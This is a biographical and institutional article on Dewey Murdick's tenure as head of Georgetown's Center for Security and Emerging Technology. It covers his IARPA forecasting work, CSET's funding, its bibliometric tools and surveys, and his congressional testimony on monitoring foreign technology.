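# Dewey Murdick as head of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2021 to 2025

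## Murdick's career and his years at the head of CSET

Dewey Murdick, a physicist by training and a former research manager in the US government, led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) from 2021 until September 2025. CSET is a policy research centre in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Jason Matheny, a former head of the research agency that serves US intelligence, founded it in early 2019 with help from Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist who had studied China's AI industry from Beijing. Its staff study what new technologies mean for national and international security. CSET (2025) lists its current subjects as artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology. It describes its audience as "decision-makers", which has mostly meant the White House, federal agencies and Congress, with some foreign governments. Open Philanthropy,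 a grantmaking organisation, provided most of its funding.

Murdick was the centre's second leader and came to the job from its data team, which he had built. He had spent much of his earlier career on the problem of how a government can notice an important technology early, when the evidence is scattered across more papers and patents than anyone could read.

### From physics to intelligence research

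Murdick earned a bachelor's degree in physics at Andrews University and a doctorate in engineering physics at the University of Virginia. FedInsider's *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball*, a profile from his years in intelligence research, describes his dissertation and early jobs. His dissertation simulated how gallium arsenide, a semiconductor, assembles atom by atom. He wrote payroll and inventory software in COBOL, an old business programming language, and briefly taught elementary school. His first government job was as a scientific and technical analyst for the Army.

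By June 2010 he was a programme manager at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays outside teams for research that US intelligence agencies want but that may well fail. CSET credits him with co-founding an "anticipatory intelligence" office there. The term covers forecasts of significant world events, and IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* requires each programme to compare its forecasts with what then happened and count the false alarms and misses.

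This was most likely the Office for Anticipating Surprise, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), IARPA's parent body, still called new in August 2015. Matheny was then the office's director, and ODNI was promoting him to director of IARPA (ODNI, 2015).

### FUSE, a machine for spotting new fields

IARPA's *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) Program* page lists Murdick as the programme's manager. His slides from a June 2010 briefing for prospective contractors describe the programme's design.

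The slides begin with how analysts worked at the time. To identify technologies that would soon matter, an analyst picked a field in advance, searched for key phrases in perhaps ten thousand bibliographic records, and spent months on the result. This method finds only what the analyst already suspects. Murdick made the same point about search engines to FedInsider, asking, "But what if you don't know what you're looking for?"

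FUSE rested on the hypothesis that a technology's emergence leaves traces in published papers and patents, and that software can pick these up. Murdick (2010), in *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition*, defined emergence as the whole path of a technical capability from discovery or invention through exploration, adoption and application to diffusion. The thing to be ranked was a "technical area", meaning a set of a hundred or more related documents on a theme that shifts over time. The system was to work in five stages:

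1. Software reads the full text of each document and marks what it finds there: which sentences state a goal, a method or a result, who did the work and where, who paid, and how the writers speak of earlier work.
2. It combines these marks across related documents into features, such as a concept or an organisation, that it can follow from year to year.
3. It reduces each feature's history to a few landmarks (an inflection point, a peak, a plateau) and compares their sequence with a library of telling patterns.
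4. Statistical models turn the patterns into scores on three questions. Has a new capability appeared? Is it maturing? Is anyone applying it?
5. The system ranks all technical areas by score and gives the analyst a queue, with the evidence behind each entry open to audit.

One of Murdick's worked examples was the DNA microarray, a chip that measures the activity of many genes at once. Its inventors filed a patent application in June 1989 and published in *Science* in February 1991. The first academic papers on its applications came in 1993, and the company Affymetrix had its GeneChip in 1994. Over the following decade, papers on microarrays spread from biochemistry into oncology, computer science and statistics. Ideally, an analyst with FUSE would have seen that sequence while it was still under way.

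With hindsight, any successful technology has a trail like this, and many failures may have one too. Murdick's plan tried to address this problem. IARPA would supply case studies of fields that had emerged and fields that had not, and would add spurious documents to test whether the rankings held up. Experts would then judge the top of each queue under a protocol published beforehand. The first phase had no numerical target. After that, more than 60% of the top entries were to count as "high priority for review", and later more than 80%. The target dropped to 70% for the last phase, which had the harder task of finding capabilities that arise where several dissimilar fields meet. The finished system was also to process a month's new literature, across all technical areas, in under 24 hours. The phases added up to five years.

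IARPA awarded contracts to four teams, led by BAE Systems, Columbia University, Raytheon BBN Technologies and SRI International, according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery of Emerging Technical Capabilities* (2011). The teams first took technologies that had already succeeded, such as flash memory, and ran their models on the literature of the preceding decades to see whether it contained signs that those technologies would succeed. Murdick told FedInsider that the work was "really hard" and that he believed it would succeed.

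### What came of it

The programme narrowed over time. It first aimed to nominate groups of documents, in English and at least two other languages, that represented whole fields. IARPA's later *Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE)* describes a system that ranks technical terms in English and Chinese, and it does not list BAE among the prime contractors. Terms are an easier target than fields but a less ambitious one, because software can count a term only after people have started to use it.

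BAE's researchers did publish figures. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Scientists Utilizing New Funding To Develop Computers That Help Search Out the New Technologies* (2012) places their team in FUSE. ARBITER, the system they described in 2015, follows much the same design. It computed more than 200 indicators for each term and fed some of them into a Bayesian network, a model that updates the probability of an outcome as evidence comes in. In the test, ARBITER read patents up to a given year and forecast which terms would show a significant rise in use three years later.

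In *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues reported that ARBITER caught about half of the terms that took off in English patents (a recall of 0.49), and that about half of the terms it picked did take off (a precision of 0.52). For Chinese patents, recall was 0.47 and precision was 0.61, but the researchers attributed the higher precision mostly to Chinese patents containing more rising terms.

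These numbers do not show whether FUSE met Murdick's targets, which depended on experts deciding that an area was worth examining. The best single predictors were measures of momentum, such as growth in the number of organisations already using a term. Such measures help an analyst with too much to read, but they give little warning of a technology that few people have begun to write about, and early warning was the programme's main attraction.

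IARPA commissioned a study of its potential customers for technology forecasts. *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* (Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta, 2016) drew on interviews at eleven agencies, from the CIA to the Energy Information Administration. Officials inside and outside the intelligence agencies distrusted automated tools. They wanted help keeping up with the present state of a field more than they wanted predictions, and they insisted that an analyst interpret a tool's output before it reached a decision-maker. CSET's Map of Science, an online tool that groups the world's research papers into clusters, later offered something close to what they had asked for.

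Murdick had moved on by August 2015. Matheny was then managing FUSE, according to AFCEA's *DNI Clapper Names New IARPA Director*, along with ForeST, a programme that pooled the forecasts of thousands of scientists and engineers. IARPA says ForeST built directly on FUSE. Matheny had therefore taken over Murdick's main programme before he founded CSET, where Murdick later succeeded him.

### Homeland Security, Chan Zuckerberg and the move to Georgetown

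At the Department of Homeland Security, Murdick served as Chief Analytics Officer and Deputy Chief Scientist and played a central part in overseeing the department's research and development portfolio. During this period he also became connected with Meta, a Canadian start-up whose software helped scientists search the research literature. (Facebook took the same name only in 2021.) In a 2017 announcement, Meta's founder listed "Dewey Murdick (US DHS)" among his advisers and also thanked IARPA and SRI International. Meta had made an agreement with SRI to bring FUSE technology to working scientists, according to a press release cited in Wikipedia's *Meta (academic company)*.

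In January 2017 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, agreed to buy the start-up, Fortune (2017) reported. The company had licensed ideas from FUSE, the programme Murdick had started as an official. Murdick became the philanthropy's Director of Science Analytics. His team developed metrics and did machine-learning and statistical research. According to an earlier biography, IDGA's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, this work supported the product Meta.

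He then joined CSET as its founding Director of Data Science. Georgetown credits him with creating the centre's capacity for data analysis. CSET worked with the White House and several research groups on one early product, CORD-19, a shared collection of scholarly articles on the coronavirus.

### Interim director, director, executive director

Matheny left in March 2021 to join the Biden administration. FedScoop listed three titles for him, at the White House, its Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, and reported that Murdick had taken over as interim director. CSET also called Murdick interim director that spring. Matheny became president of RAND, a much larger research organisation, in July 2022 and did not return to CSET.

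Murdick was interim director only briefly. When the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, announced new members of its AI task force on 19 August 2021, it listed him as CSET's director (CNAS, 2021). He still had that title when he testified to the Senate intelligence committee in May 2022. His title changed to executive director some time in the following months, since he used it to sign CSET's letter reviewing 2022. Accounts that start his tenure in 2022 may be counting from the new title, but he had been running the centre for a year by then. A biographical note attached to CSET's *AI threats loom over cautious Congress* (2024) gives his dates as 2021 to 2025, without separating the periods under each title.

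Murdick managed CSET day to day and handled its relations with government, foundations and industry. He also testified to Congress several times and held unpaid advisory posts. In 2022 these included roles in the OECD's network of AI experts and in a data working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

CSET had done most of its growing before Murdick took charge. It had two people in 2019 and more than 50 full-time staff soon after he took over. In CSET's *Letter from the Executive Director*, which reviews 2023, he put the number at more than 60. Yet 21 people had joined in 2022 alone, so many must have left. CSET would not have seen all of these departures as losses, because preparing staff for government was one of its purposes, and former employees had gone to the National Security Council and Congress.

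Murdick made his largest organisational change in 2022, when he regrouped the analysts around lines of research and launched two units. The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes data tools, and the Foundational Research Grants programme, which Toner came to direct, pays for technical research outside CSET. Murdick, who had taken over a fast-growing centre from its founder, said he wanted a "sustainable and more manageable organization".

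### The handover to Toner, and Murdick's work since

Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025. CSET praised Murdick's leadership in its announcement but gave no reason for his departure. In its newsletter that month, CSET credited him with "nearly five years leading the organization" (CSET, 2025), though March 2021 to the start of September 2025 is about four and a half years.

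Like Murdick when he was chosen in 2021, Toner had been at the centre from the beginning. She served as interim head for longer than he had, and still held the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026. By August 2026, CSET and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* page listed her as executive director, without the interim label, and she still leads the centre in late 2026.

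Murdick stayed at Georgetown but moved into quite different work. He is now a Professor of the Practice in the School of Foreign Service and a senior fellow, and works with two of the university's teaching and innovation units, Red House and the Center for New Designs in Learning and Scholarship. According to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick* page, he leads research into how students can work with AI without damaging their critical thinking or attention, which the university calls human-AI teaming. He is also developing forms of lifelong learning meant to improve cost, quality and access together.

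## How CSET was funded and how it did its research

### One main funder

CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), launched the centre in January 2019 with a grant of $55 million over five years. According to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it added $8 million in January 2021, while Matheny was still director, and $38.92 million over three years that August, under Murdick. Another $3.33 million the same month brought the total to about $105 million, which was to last until 2025. CSET also had smaller-scale support from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities working on public interest technology.

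The $38.92 million was for general support, so CSET could spend it on whatever research it chose. Murdick thought this set the centre apart from other think tanks, because his researchers could pick the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". General support also pays for things no single project would buy, such as database licences and engineers. By June 2024 the data science and engineering team had 14 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024). CSET could also lend staff to the government, and in 2022 four researchers began one-year fellowships at agencies such as the State, Defense and Commerce departments.

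The drawback was that CSET depended on one foundation, Open Philanthropy. In his letter reviewing 2023, Murdick promised to diversify the center's funding. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of the data team's later work, but Open Philanthropy remained by far CSET's most important backer during his tenure.

### What "data-driven" meant

Murdick called CSET's work "data-driven" policy research. Analysts started with a question an official might ask, such as whether China was overtaking the United States in AI. The data team looked for relevant papers, patents, investments or job profiles to count. The analysts then considered the counts alongside other evidence, including Chinese documents that CSET had translated (more than 500 by the end of 2023), and wrote a report with policy options.

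This works only if what is counted is a fair proxy for what the official cares about. Counting Chinese AI papers, for instance, requires deciding which papers are about AI, and nobody had a good way to do that when CSET opened. Much of the centre's technical work went into this problem and into finding research fields that an analyst would not think to search for.

### How the Map of Science works

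The Map of Science was CSET's answer to the second problem, which Murdick had already worked on at IARPA. He and SciTech Strategies, a firm that specialises in charting research, helped develop the concept. CSET launched the tool in October 2021, according to CSET's *Map of Science* (2023), and made it free to use. Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*, a paper that Murdick co-wrote, described how they built the original version:

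1. They merged four databases of scholarly literature, one of them Chinese, with 382.8 million records between them. If two records agreed on at least three of six identifiers (such as title, year and authors' surnames), the software treated them as the same document. A second pass caught near-matches in the wording, leaving 237.6 million documents.
2. They set aside every document without a known citation link, which was more than half. From the rest they took the 54.7 million articles that both cited other work and had citations of their own, and connected them in a network of 1.4 billion links.
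3. An algorithm called Leiden sorted these articles into groups. It looks for the grouping with the highest modularity, meaning that links inside the groups outnumber by as much as possible the links that chance would put there. The team tuned it to produce groups of several hundred articles on average, erased groups with fewer than 50, and assigned leftover articles to the cluster with which they shared the most links. The result was 126,915 clusters holding 104.9 million articles.
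4. Software then described each cluster from the records of its articles: the main fields, the most telling phrases, the countries and institutions of the authors, the rate of growth.
5. A classifier marked individual papers as AI or not, and the share of AI papers in a cluster showed how far the cluster belonged to the field. The team counted 600 large AI clusters.
6. A statistical model forecast which clusters would grow unusually fast over the next three years. It used the age of the articles and of the citations to them, the number of articles in leading journals and conferences, and past growth. It picked 161 of the 600 AI clusters.

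The clusters were stable, since repeated runs from different random starting points scored almost the same. It is less clear whether they matched real subjects. The team checked this against review articles, because a review is usually meant to cover one coherent topic. On average, only 24% of a review's references fell in the same cluster as the review itself, so the clusters were often much narrower than the topics a specialist would define, or cut across them.

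Grouping papers by citation could also put unrelated papers in the same cluster. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Big changes to the Map of Science* gives this as the reason for rebuilding the map in December 2025, three months after Murdick left. The new version groups papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts as well as by citation, and has nearly 92,000 clusters.

The map's coverage of Chinese research is a more awkward weakness, given CSET's interest in China. The original map drew on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) lists CSET's sources as of December 2024, and the database is no longer among them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the map now warns users that the map omits papers available only in China-based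 journals, and that they should not draw definitive conclusions from it about Chinese research trends.

CSET was also more modest about prediction than IARPA had been. "Data alone cannot predict scientific revolutions," its researchers wrote in *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*. They suggested that an organisation start with papers by its own staff, find the clusters that contain them, and use the map's data to decide which clusters deserved attention.

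### Deciding which papers are about AI

The classifier in step 5 came from a paper Murdick wrote with two colleagues before he became director. CSET had first tried a list of 100 search terms, including "back propagation" and "self driving car". The list worked best on papers from 2019, the year CSET compiled it, and steadily worse on earlier ones, because the vocabulary of AI changes quickly.

In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (2020), Dunham, Melot and Murdick used AI researchers' own judgement to decide which papers counted as AI. Scientists who post papers on arXiv, an open online repository, tag them by subject, and editors review the tags. The team counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of six tags: artificial intelligence, language processing, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. About 107,000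 of the 1.06 million papers posted between 2010 and 2019 did. The team then trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it would have one of these tags. They could run the trained model on databases without tags, and update it as the field's use of the tags changed.

They scored each method on precision (few false hits), recall (few misses) and F1, which combines the other two and is low if either is low. Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham later reported results for an improved model in *Identifying AI Research* (2023).

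| Method, tested on arXiv papers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's keyword list | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Keyword method adapted from the publisher Elsevier | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| SciBERT classifier, 2020 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Improved classifier, 2023 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The classifier's main advantage was that it found most of the AI papers, while the keyword list missed more than half. Outside arXiv, Dunham and colleagues had no correct labels to compare against, so they could check only whether the results were plausible. The results mostly were, and the language-processing model marked at least 98% of the papers from three conferences on that subject. But the method had the same gaps as arXiv, notably in applied fields such as agriculture and medicine, and it worked only on English text. CSET went on using keywords for Chinese-language papers, as it explained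 in *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI*.

Washington often asks how China and the United States compare in AI research. China clearly publishes more papers, but the size of its lead depends a good deal on the method used to identify AI papers. Schoeberl and colleagues tried four methods on 72 million publications. The share of AI papers with an author at a Chinese institution was 35% when they used the map's clusters and 44% when they used keywords, while the American share stayed at 13 or 14%. Together, the methods identified five million papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000.

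CSET put the same data into other public tools. The Research Almanac shows how much research each emerging field produces and who produces it, and PARAT (the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker) covers companies. Two more tools, Scout and AGORA, deal with other material. Scout helps users find Chinese technology news, and AGORA is a collection of laws and other documents on AI governance.

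### A test case: does computing power hold researchers back?

CSET asked AI researchers what they lacked, because counting papers could not show this. Many policymakers assumed that the scarce resource in AI research was computing power, or "compute". If so, a government could help its own researchers by buying them compute and slow a rival's researchers by withholding it. The $2.25 billion proposed for a National AI Research Resource, a shared public facility, was based on this assumption.

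For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States. They compiled a list of 27,172 authors from 20 leading AI journals and conferences, and another of 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, nearly all in the late spring and summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. If the survey went to everyone on both lists, fewer than 2% replied. Two-thirds of those who finished it worked in universities and 29% in industry.

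When asked about the project that had contributed most to their field, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, although 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they were short of compute. While 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress, only 40% expected the same of the next decade, for which better algorithms ranked first, at 53%.

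The gap between universities and companies was smaller than the researchers had expected from earlier work. Academics spent less money, but their most demanding projects used about as many GPU-hours (hours of work by a graphics processor, the standard chip for AI). People who used more compute worried more about it, and the academics who used the most worried most. Gelles and colleagues concluded that a general subsidy might go mainly to people who already had plenty, and so widen the inequality it was meant to reduce.

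Some of the comparisons were biased towards talent. Almost anyone will say that skill mattered to a successful project, but the option for compute specified "large amounts", which many good projects don't need. An hour on an old processor also counted the same as an hour on a new one. People also adapt their projects to the resources they have. One respondent was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked", so the survey may have missed a good deal of research that nobody tried because they lacked the resources.

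In 2026 the result looks reasonable for the typical American AI researcher of 2022, but it was a poor guide to where the field was going. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute constrained work on the largest models, but treated this as the problem of a small minority. Musser, a co-author of the survey, warned in The Hill against policies built around "a few important but anomalous language models". Those models are now the industry's main business and the main subject of AI policy.

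The balance between talent and compute may also be shifting as AI systems take over research tasks. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a possible limit 11 times and data five times, and one researcher expected human time to "drop out" as a constraint. If that happens, a shortage of talent becomes a shortage of compute, because automated researchers run on it. How tight that limit would be is still disputed, and according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), nobody has publicly established how far compute holds back frontier research. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how university groups without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best systems.

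CSET had a second argument against relying on compute as a policy lever. Lohn and Musser (2022) predicted in *AI and Compute* that compute for the largest models could not keep growing for long at its recent rate. OpenAI had estimated in 2018 that this compute was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace it would have risen almost 18,000-fold in the four years after the forecast. It rose far less, so the narrow prediction was right. But in May 2023 CSET went further in *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, presenting the slowdown to policymakers as one reason why compute "isn't the all-purpose lever" they wished for. That conclusion does not follow, because even if growth slows a great deal, it may still be that only a few very rich companies can afford the largest models, and this concentration is what makes compute attractive to regulators.

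### What CSET could claim to have influenced

In his annual letters, Murdick wrote that CSET's research had contributed to several government decisions. The evidence for these claims varies a lot by decision.

The best documented case concerns the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications. In October 2022 CSET published a report on inconsistent federal, state and local rules for buying foreign communications equipment. That November the FCC banned new sales of such equipment from Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese companies, and CSET says the order cited its report. Outsiders can check a citation, which shows that officials found the report useful but not that it changed their minds. Congress had ordered the FCC a year earlier to adopt such a ban, so CSET's work could have supported the decision but could hardly have caused it.

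CSET also listed citations by the White House, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on AI, though Matheny was a member of that commission. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used some of CSET's translations in its 2022 annual report. Translation may be the clearest kind of contribution, since most of the report's readers could not have read the originals.

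Murdick later wrote that CSET's early work on the chip supply chain "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act, the August 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. His only evidence was that CSET had studied the subject for years before Congress passed the law. The work may have helped, but a worldwide chip shortage and the industry's lobbying were also pushing Congress to pass it.

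CSET made a similar claim about visas. In January 2022 the Biden administration made it easier for some foreign graduates and scientists to work in the United States, and CSET pointed out that it had recommended such changes in 2019 and 2020. In this case, its advice could plausibly have reached the administration through Matheny and other former staff who had moved to the White House. But universities and technology companies had long wanted similar changes, and CSET offered no record of an official acting on its advice.

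Murdick also said that CSET's work on AI and disinformation, published in May 2021, gave policymakers an 18-month head start on ChatGPT, but he did not say what they did with the time. ChatGPT did come out 18 months later, in November 2022.

### How independent was it?

Open Philanthropy filed its grants to CSET under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". It said it made the first one because it thought national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races, and it wanted them to have advisers who took such risks seriously. It praised Matheny for his attention to these risks. Toner, another founder, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

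Open Philanthropy did have an agenda, though not quite the one that critics later had in mind. In 2019 it worried that heavy regulation of AI would come too early and do harm, and it listed as a risk of the grant that CSET might hasten such regulation. It also wrote that it "would need to reconsider" its support if Matheny left. Five months after he did, it gave Murdick the $38.92 million, so it evidently believed that Murdick would also provide what it wanted from CSET.

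Criticism of Open Philanthropy's reach in Washington became prominent in October 2023, when Politico reported that the foundation was funding AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that this network would draw attention to long-term risks and away from more immediate ones, according to Fortune's (2023) summary of the story. CSET was involved both as a recipient of Open Philanthropy's money and as a host of fellows from Horizon, a separate organisation. Open Philanthropy had incubated Horizon's fellowship and given almost $3 million for its 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.* An Open Philanthropy spokesman replied that the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. That reply concerned Horizon's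 fellows, not Open Philanthropy's direct funding of CSET.

Toner says that CSET had no house view and that most of its staff were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI as capable as people across the board was coming soon. She is not a neutral source, but the compute survey supports her. Many of the people most worried about advanced AI saw control of compute as the best available policy tool, and CSET spent its main funder's money on research in which it advised policymakers to expect less from that approach. Murdick also wrote that discussion of compute and AI governance could "drift toward groupthink". If the funding had an effect, it more likely influenced which subjects CSET studied than what CSET concluded about them.

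A different conflict arose over *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET paper on how governments and companies can show that their promises about AI are sincere. Toner, one of its three authors, also sat on OpenAI's board. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's decision to hold back its own chatbot. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner that this damaged the company, and she defended the paper as academic analysis. The quarrel became public in November, when the board dismissed Altman and reinstated him within days, and Toner gave up her seat. CSET had been willing to publish criticism of a company that one of its senior people helped to govern, but her two roles had clearly become hard to combine.

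## Monitoring foreign technology and competing with China

On 11 May 2022, Murdick testified at a public hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence about how to notice important technologies early, the subject of his years at IARPA. The other two witnesses were James Mulvenon, an analyst who had written about Chinese industrial espionage, and Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer who had for a time been in charge of export controls at the Commerce Department. In the committee's hearing record, *Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance* (2022), Murdick named three ways to compete with China: speed up American innovation, slow competitors down, and monitor science and technology around the world. He concentrated on monitoring and left most of the discussion of slowing competitors to Nikakhtar.

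### The argument for an open-source agency

"Open source" here has nothing to do with software. It means information that anyone can lawfully get, such as journal articles, patents, company records and procurement notices. Murdick's argument, with some steps that he and his colleagues had spelled out earlier, went like this:

1. Much of the world's important research now happens outside the United States, and China is working hard to end its dependence on foreign technology.
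2. China employs more than 60,000 people to collect and analyse open sources on other countries' science.
3. Their work has sped up China's rise and protects it from surprises.
4. No part of the US government has an answer to this on a useful scale.
5. The intelligence agencies can't provide one, because they don't study American companies and they treat public sources as an extra to go with secrets.
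6. The United States should therefore build a separate body that works mainly from unclassified sources and covers both foreign and American technology.

CSET had made the proposal before, in a memo that the Atlantic Council dates to September 2020, when Matheny was still director. In *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas, Murdick and Puglisi pointed out that the United States did more than two-thirds of the world's research and development in 1960 and does less than a third today. The country therefore has more to learn from abroad than it used to. The proposal also had a precedent in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media during the Cold War and has since closed.

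The 60,000 figure also appears in the memo, but without a source, a year or a definition of who counts as a collector or analyst. It probably comes from older research by Hannas and Puglisi, who wrote the 2013 book *Chinese Industrial Espionage* with Mulvenon. If so, the count may have been many years old when the senators heard it. The claim that these people sped up China's rise is plausible but hard to test, since subsidies, a huge supply of engineers and outright theft were also helping.

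Murdick's case depended on the claim that the American government lacked a comparable capability, not on the exact number. He asked for a few hundred staff, and would presumably have asked for about the same if China had 20,000. His claim about the government had good support. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said he had asked for a list of key technologies and received different ones from the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, while the Commerce Department had yet another. He recalled that until officials met to discuss Huawei and 5G, the agencies involved had never been in the same room on the subject.

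Brookings (2022) published a proposal that autumn that started from the same gap. It cited the government's trouble getting protective equipment to hospitals in spring 2020 and its confusion about the cause of the chip shortage. MITRE's *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy* also found that policymakers were not getting the analysis they needed. Both organisations, like CSET, are paid to do this kind of analysis, so they had some interest in the government wanting more of it. Warner, who was describing what he had seen, had no such interest.

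Relying on open sources has drawbacks. Nikakhtar told the committee that she had often sat in her office until three in the morning, searching public records for the real owners of companies that wanted to invest in the United States. She found some good data but never quite what she needed to finish a case. China can also cut off access to a source. Mulvenon said that Chinese industrial plans tend to disappear from the internet once they attract attention in English, and the Map of Science no longer uses the large Chinese journal database that it started with. Murdick wanted analysts to start with public information and then add classified information to fill the gaps.

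### What he wanted built, and the alternatives

Senator Martin Heinrich asked Murdick how he would set up such an organisation. Murdick imagined an independent body with a few hundred analysts and data collectors, about half of them outside Washington, because innovation happens all over the country. It would take money from any agency that wanted analysis and take part when officials made decisions. It would issue alerts when something changed and share its findings with industry and the public where appropriate. He put the cost at perhaps a couple of hundred million dollars, which he compared favourably with the price of satellites. The 2020 memo had suggested the National Science Foundation as a model for the organisation's independence.

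Mulvenon agreed that open sources suited the problem, but he preferred to use an existing agency. The CIA had recently created a mission centre for technology, and he thought it could take on strategic assessments, perhaps with help from the National Academy of Sciences, whose members know the high-tech industries better than most intelligence officers do. This would have been quicker than starting from nothing. However, Warner had just complained that intelligence agencies can examine technology abroad but not at home, and an assessment of who is ahead has to cover both.

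Nikakhtar preferred the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy. In her experience it was good at bringing agencies together, but their bureaus then tried to "torpedo one another". She wanted a president to appoint cabinet members who agreed about China. For the analysis, she suggested combining two existing government lists of technologies and using the national laboratories more. Heinrich, who often dealt with the laboratories, replied that it could be hard to get information from them in a form useful to policymakers. Murdick thought any list would quickly go out of date.

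These proposals addressed different problems. The NSC can make agencies talk to each other, but it isn't a research organisation, and better data would not stop officials who disagree about China from obstructing each other. Near the end, Warner doubted that Congress would have considered $52 billion for semiconductors without a large industry losing ground and an obvious shortage. He raised the harder question of how it would ever decide to invest in a new technology that had no such lobby. Monitoring could tell Congress about such a technology sooner, but it could not create the political pressure to fund it.

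### The Office of Global Competition Analysis

At the hearing, Senator Michael Bennet said he was preparing a bill to create an office that would compare American technology with other countries'. Murdick liked the idea, provided the office had the legal authority to study both American and foreign technology and good reasons to begin with open sources.

Bennet, Warner and Ben Sasse unveiled the bill on 9 June 2022. It would have set up an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would not have been independent like the body Murdick had described. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Bennet, Sasse Unveil Legislation to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness*, 2022), three White House bodies, including the NSC, would have managed it jointly. Its staff would have come from the intelligence agencies and several departments, and would have used classified sources alongside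 commercial data. The president's advisers would have listened to such an office, while Murdick's agency might have struggled to get their attention. But the office would also have been more exposed to changes of administration, and its staff could more easily have relied on the secret sources they knew best.

Bennet and Warner tried again in June 2023, with Todd Young as the Republican sponsor. Murdick endorsed the new version in a statement for *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2023), repeating that no part of the government had a scalable way to monitor technology. The *Global Technology Leadership Act* went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Although Murdick had persuaded some influential senators of the problem, the bill did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025, and no such office seems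 to have opened since.

### Three goals that get in each other's way

Murdick gave the House science committee a revised list of goals in *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (22 June 2023). They were to drive innovation ("run faster"), to impede adversaries in crucial areas ("tech protect") and to make sure that people could use AI safely ("consumer safety"). Safety was a new goal, added after ChatGPT came out. Monitoring was no longer a separate item, because he now wanted the government to monitor its own policies, as well as its rivals' technology, under all three goals.

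The list came from CSET's *The Policy Playbook*, which he wrote with Jack Corrigan and Melissa Flagg and which came out the same month. They argued that experts tend to work on one narrow set of policies at a time and miss what these do to everything else. A measure that serves one goal can easily damage another:

- **Run faster against consumer safety.** A company that fears falling behind may release software before it has tested it properly. Murdick worried that a "blind race" would spread the software industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things.
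- **Tech protect against run faster.** Export controls may keep advanced chips from a rival, but they also take customers away from the American companies that design the next generation.

Foreign students are another example, although Murdick did not present them as one. Restricting them would protect some research but leave fewer people to do it. At the Senate hearing, Nikakhtar had objected to Chinese nationals doing advanced chip research at an American university under a rule that exempts basic research from export controls. Murdick wanted more foreign talent, which he considered one of the country's greatest strengths. At the House hearing, a representative reminded him that, by CSET's count, two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes came from abroad.

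In the *Playbook*, CSET advised leaders to recognise the trade-offs in such conflicts and to build in ways of monitoring their policies' effects. This is sensible, and monitoring can show what a policy sacrifices. But officials still have to decide how much innovation to give up for a given amount of protection, and the *Playbook* offered no formula for that.

### Chips, satellites and the need to measure

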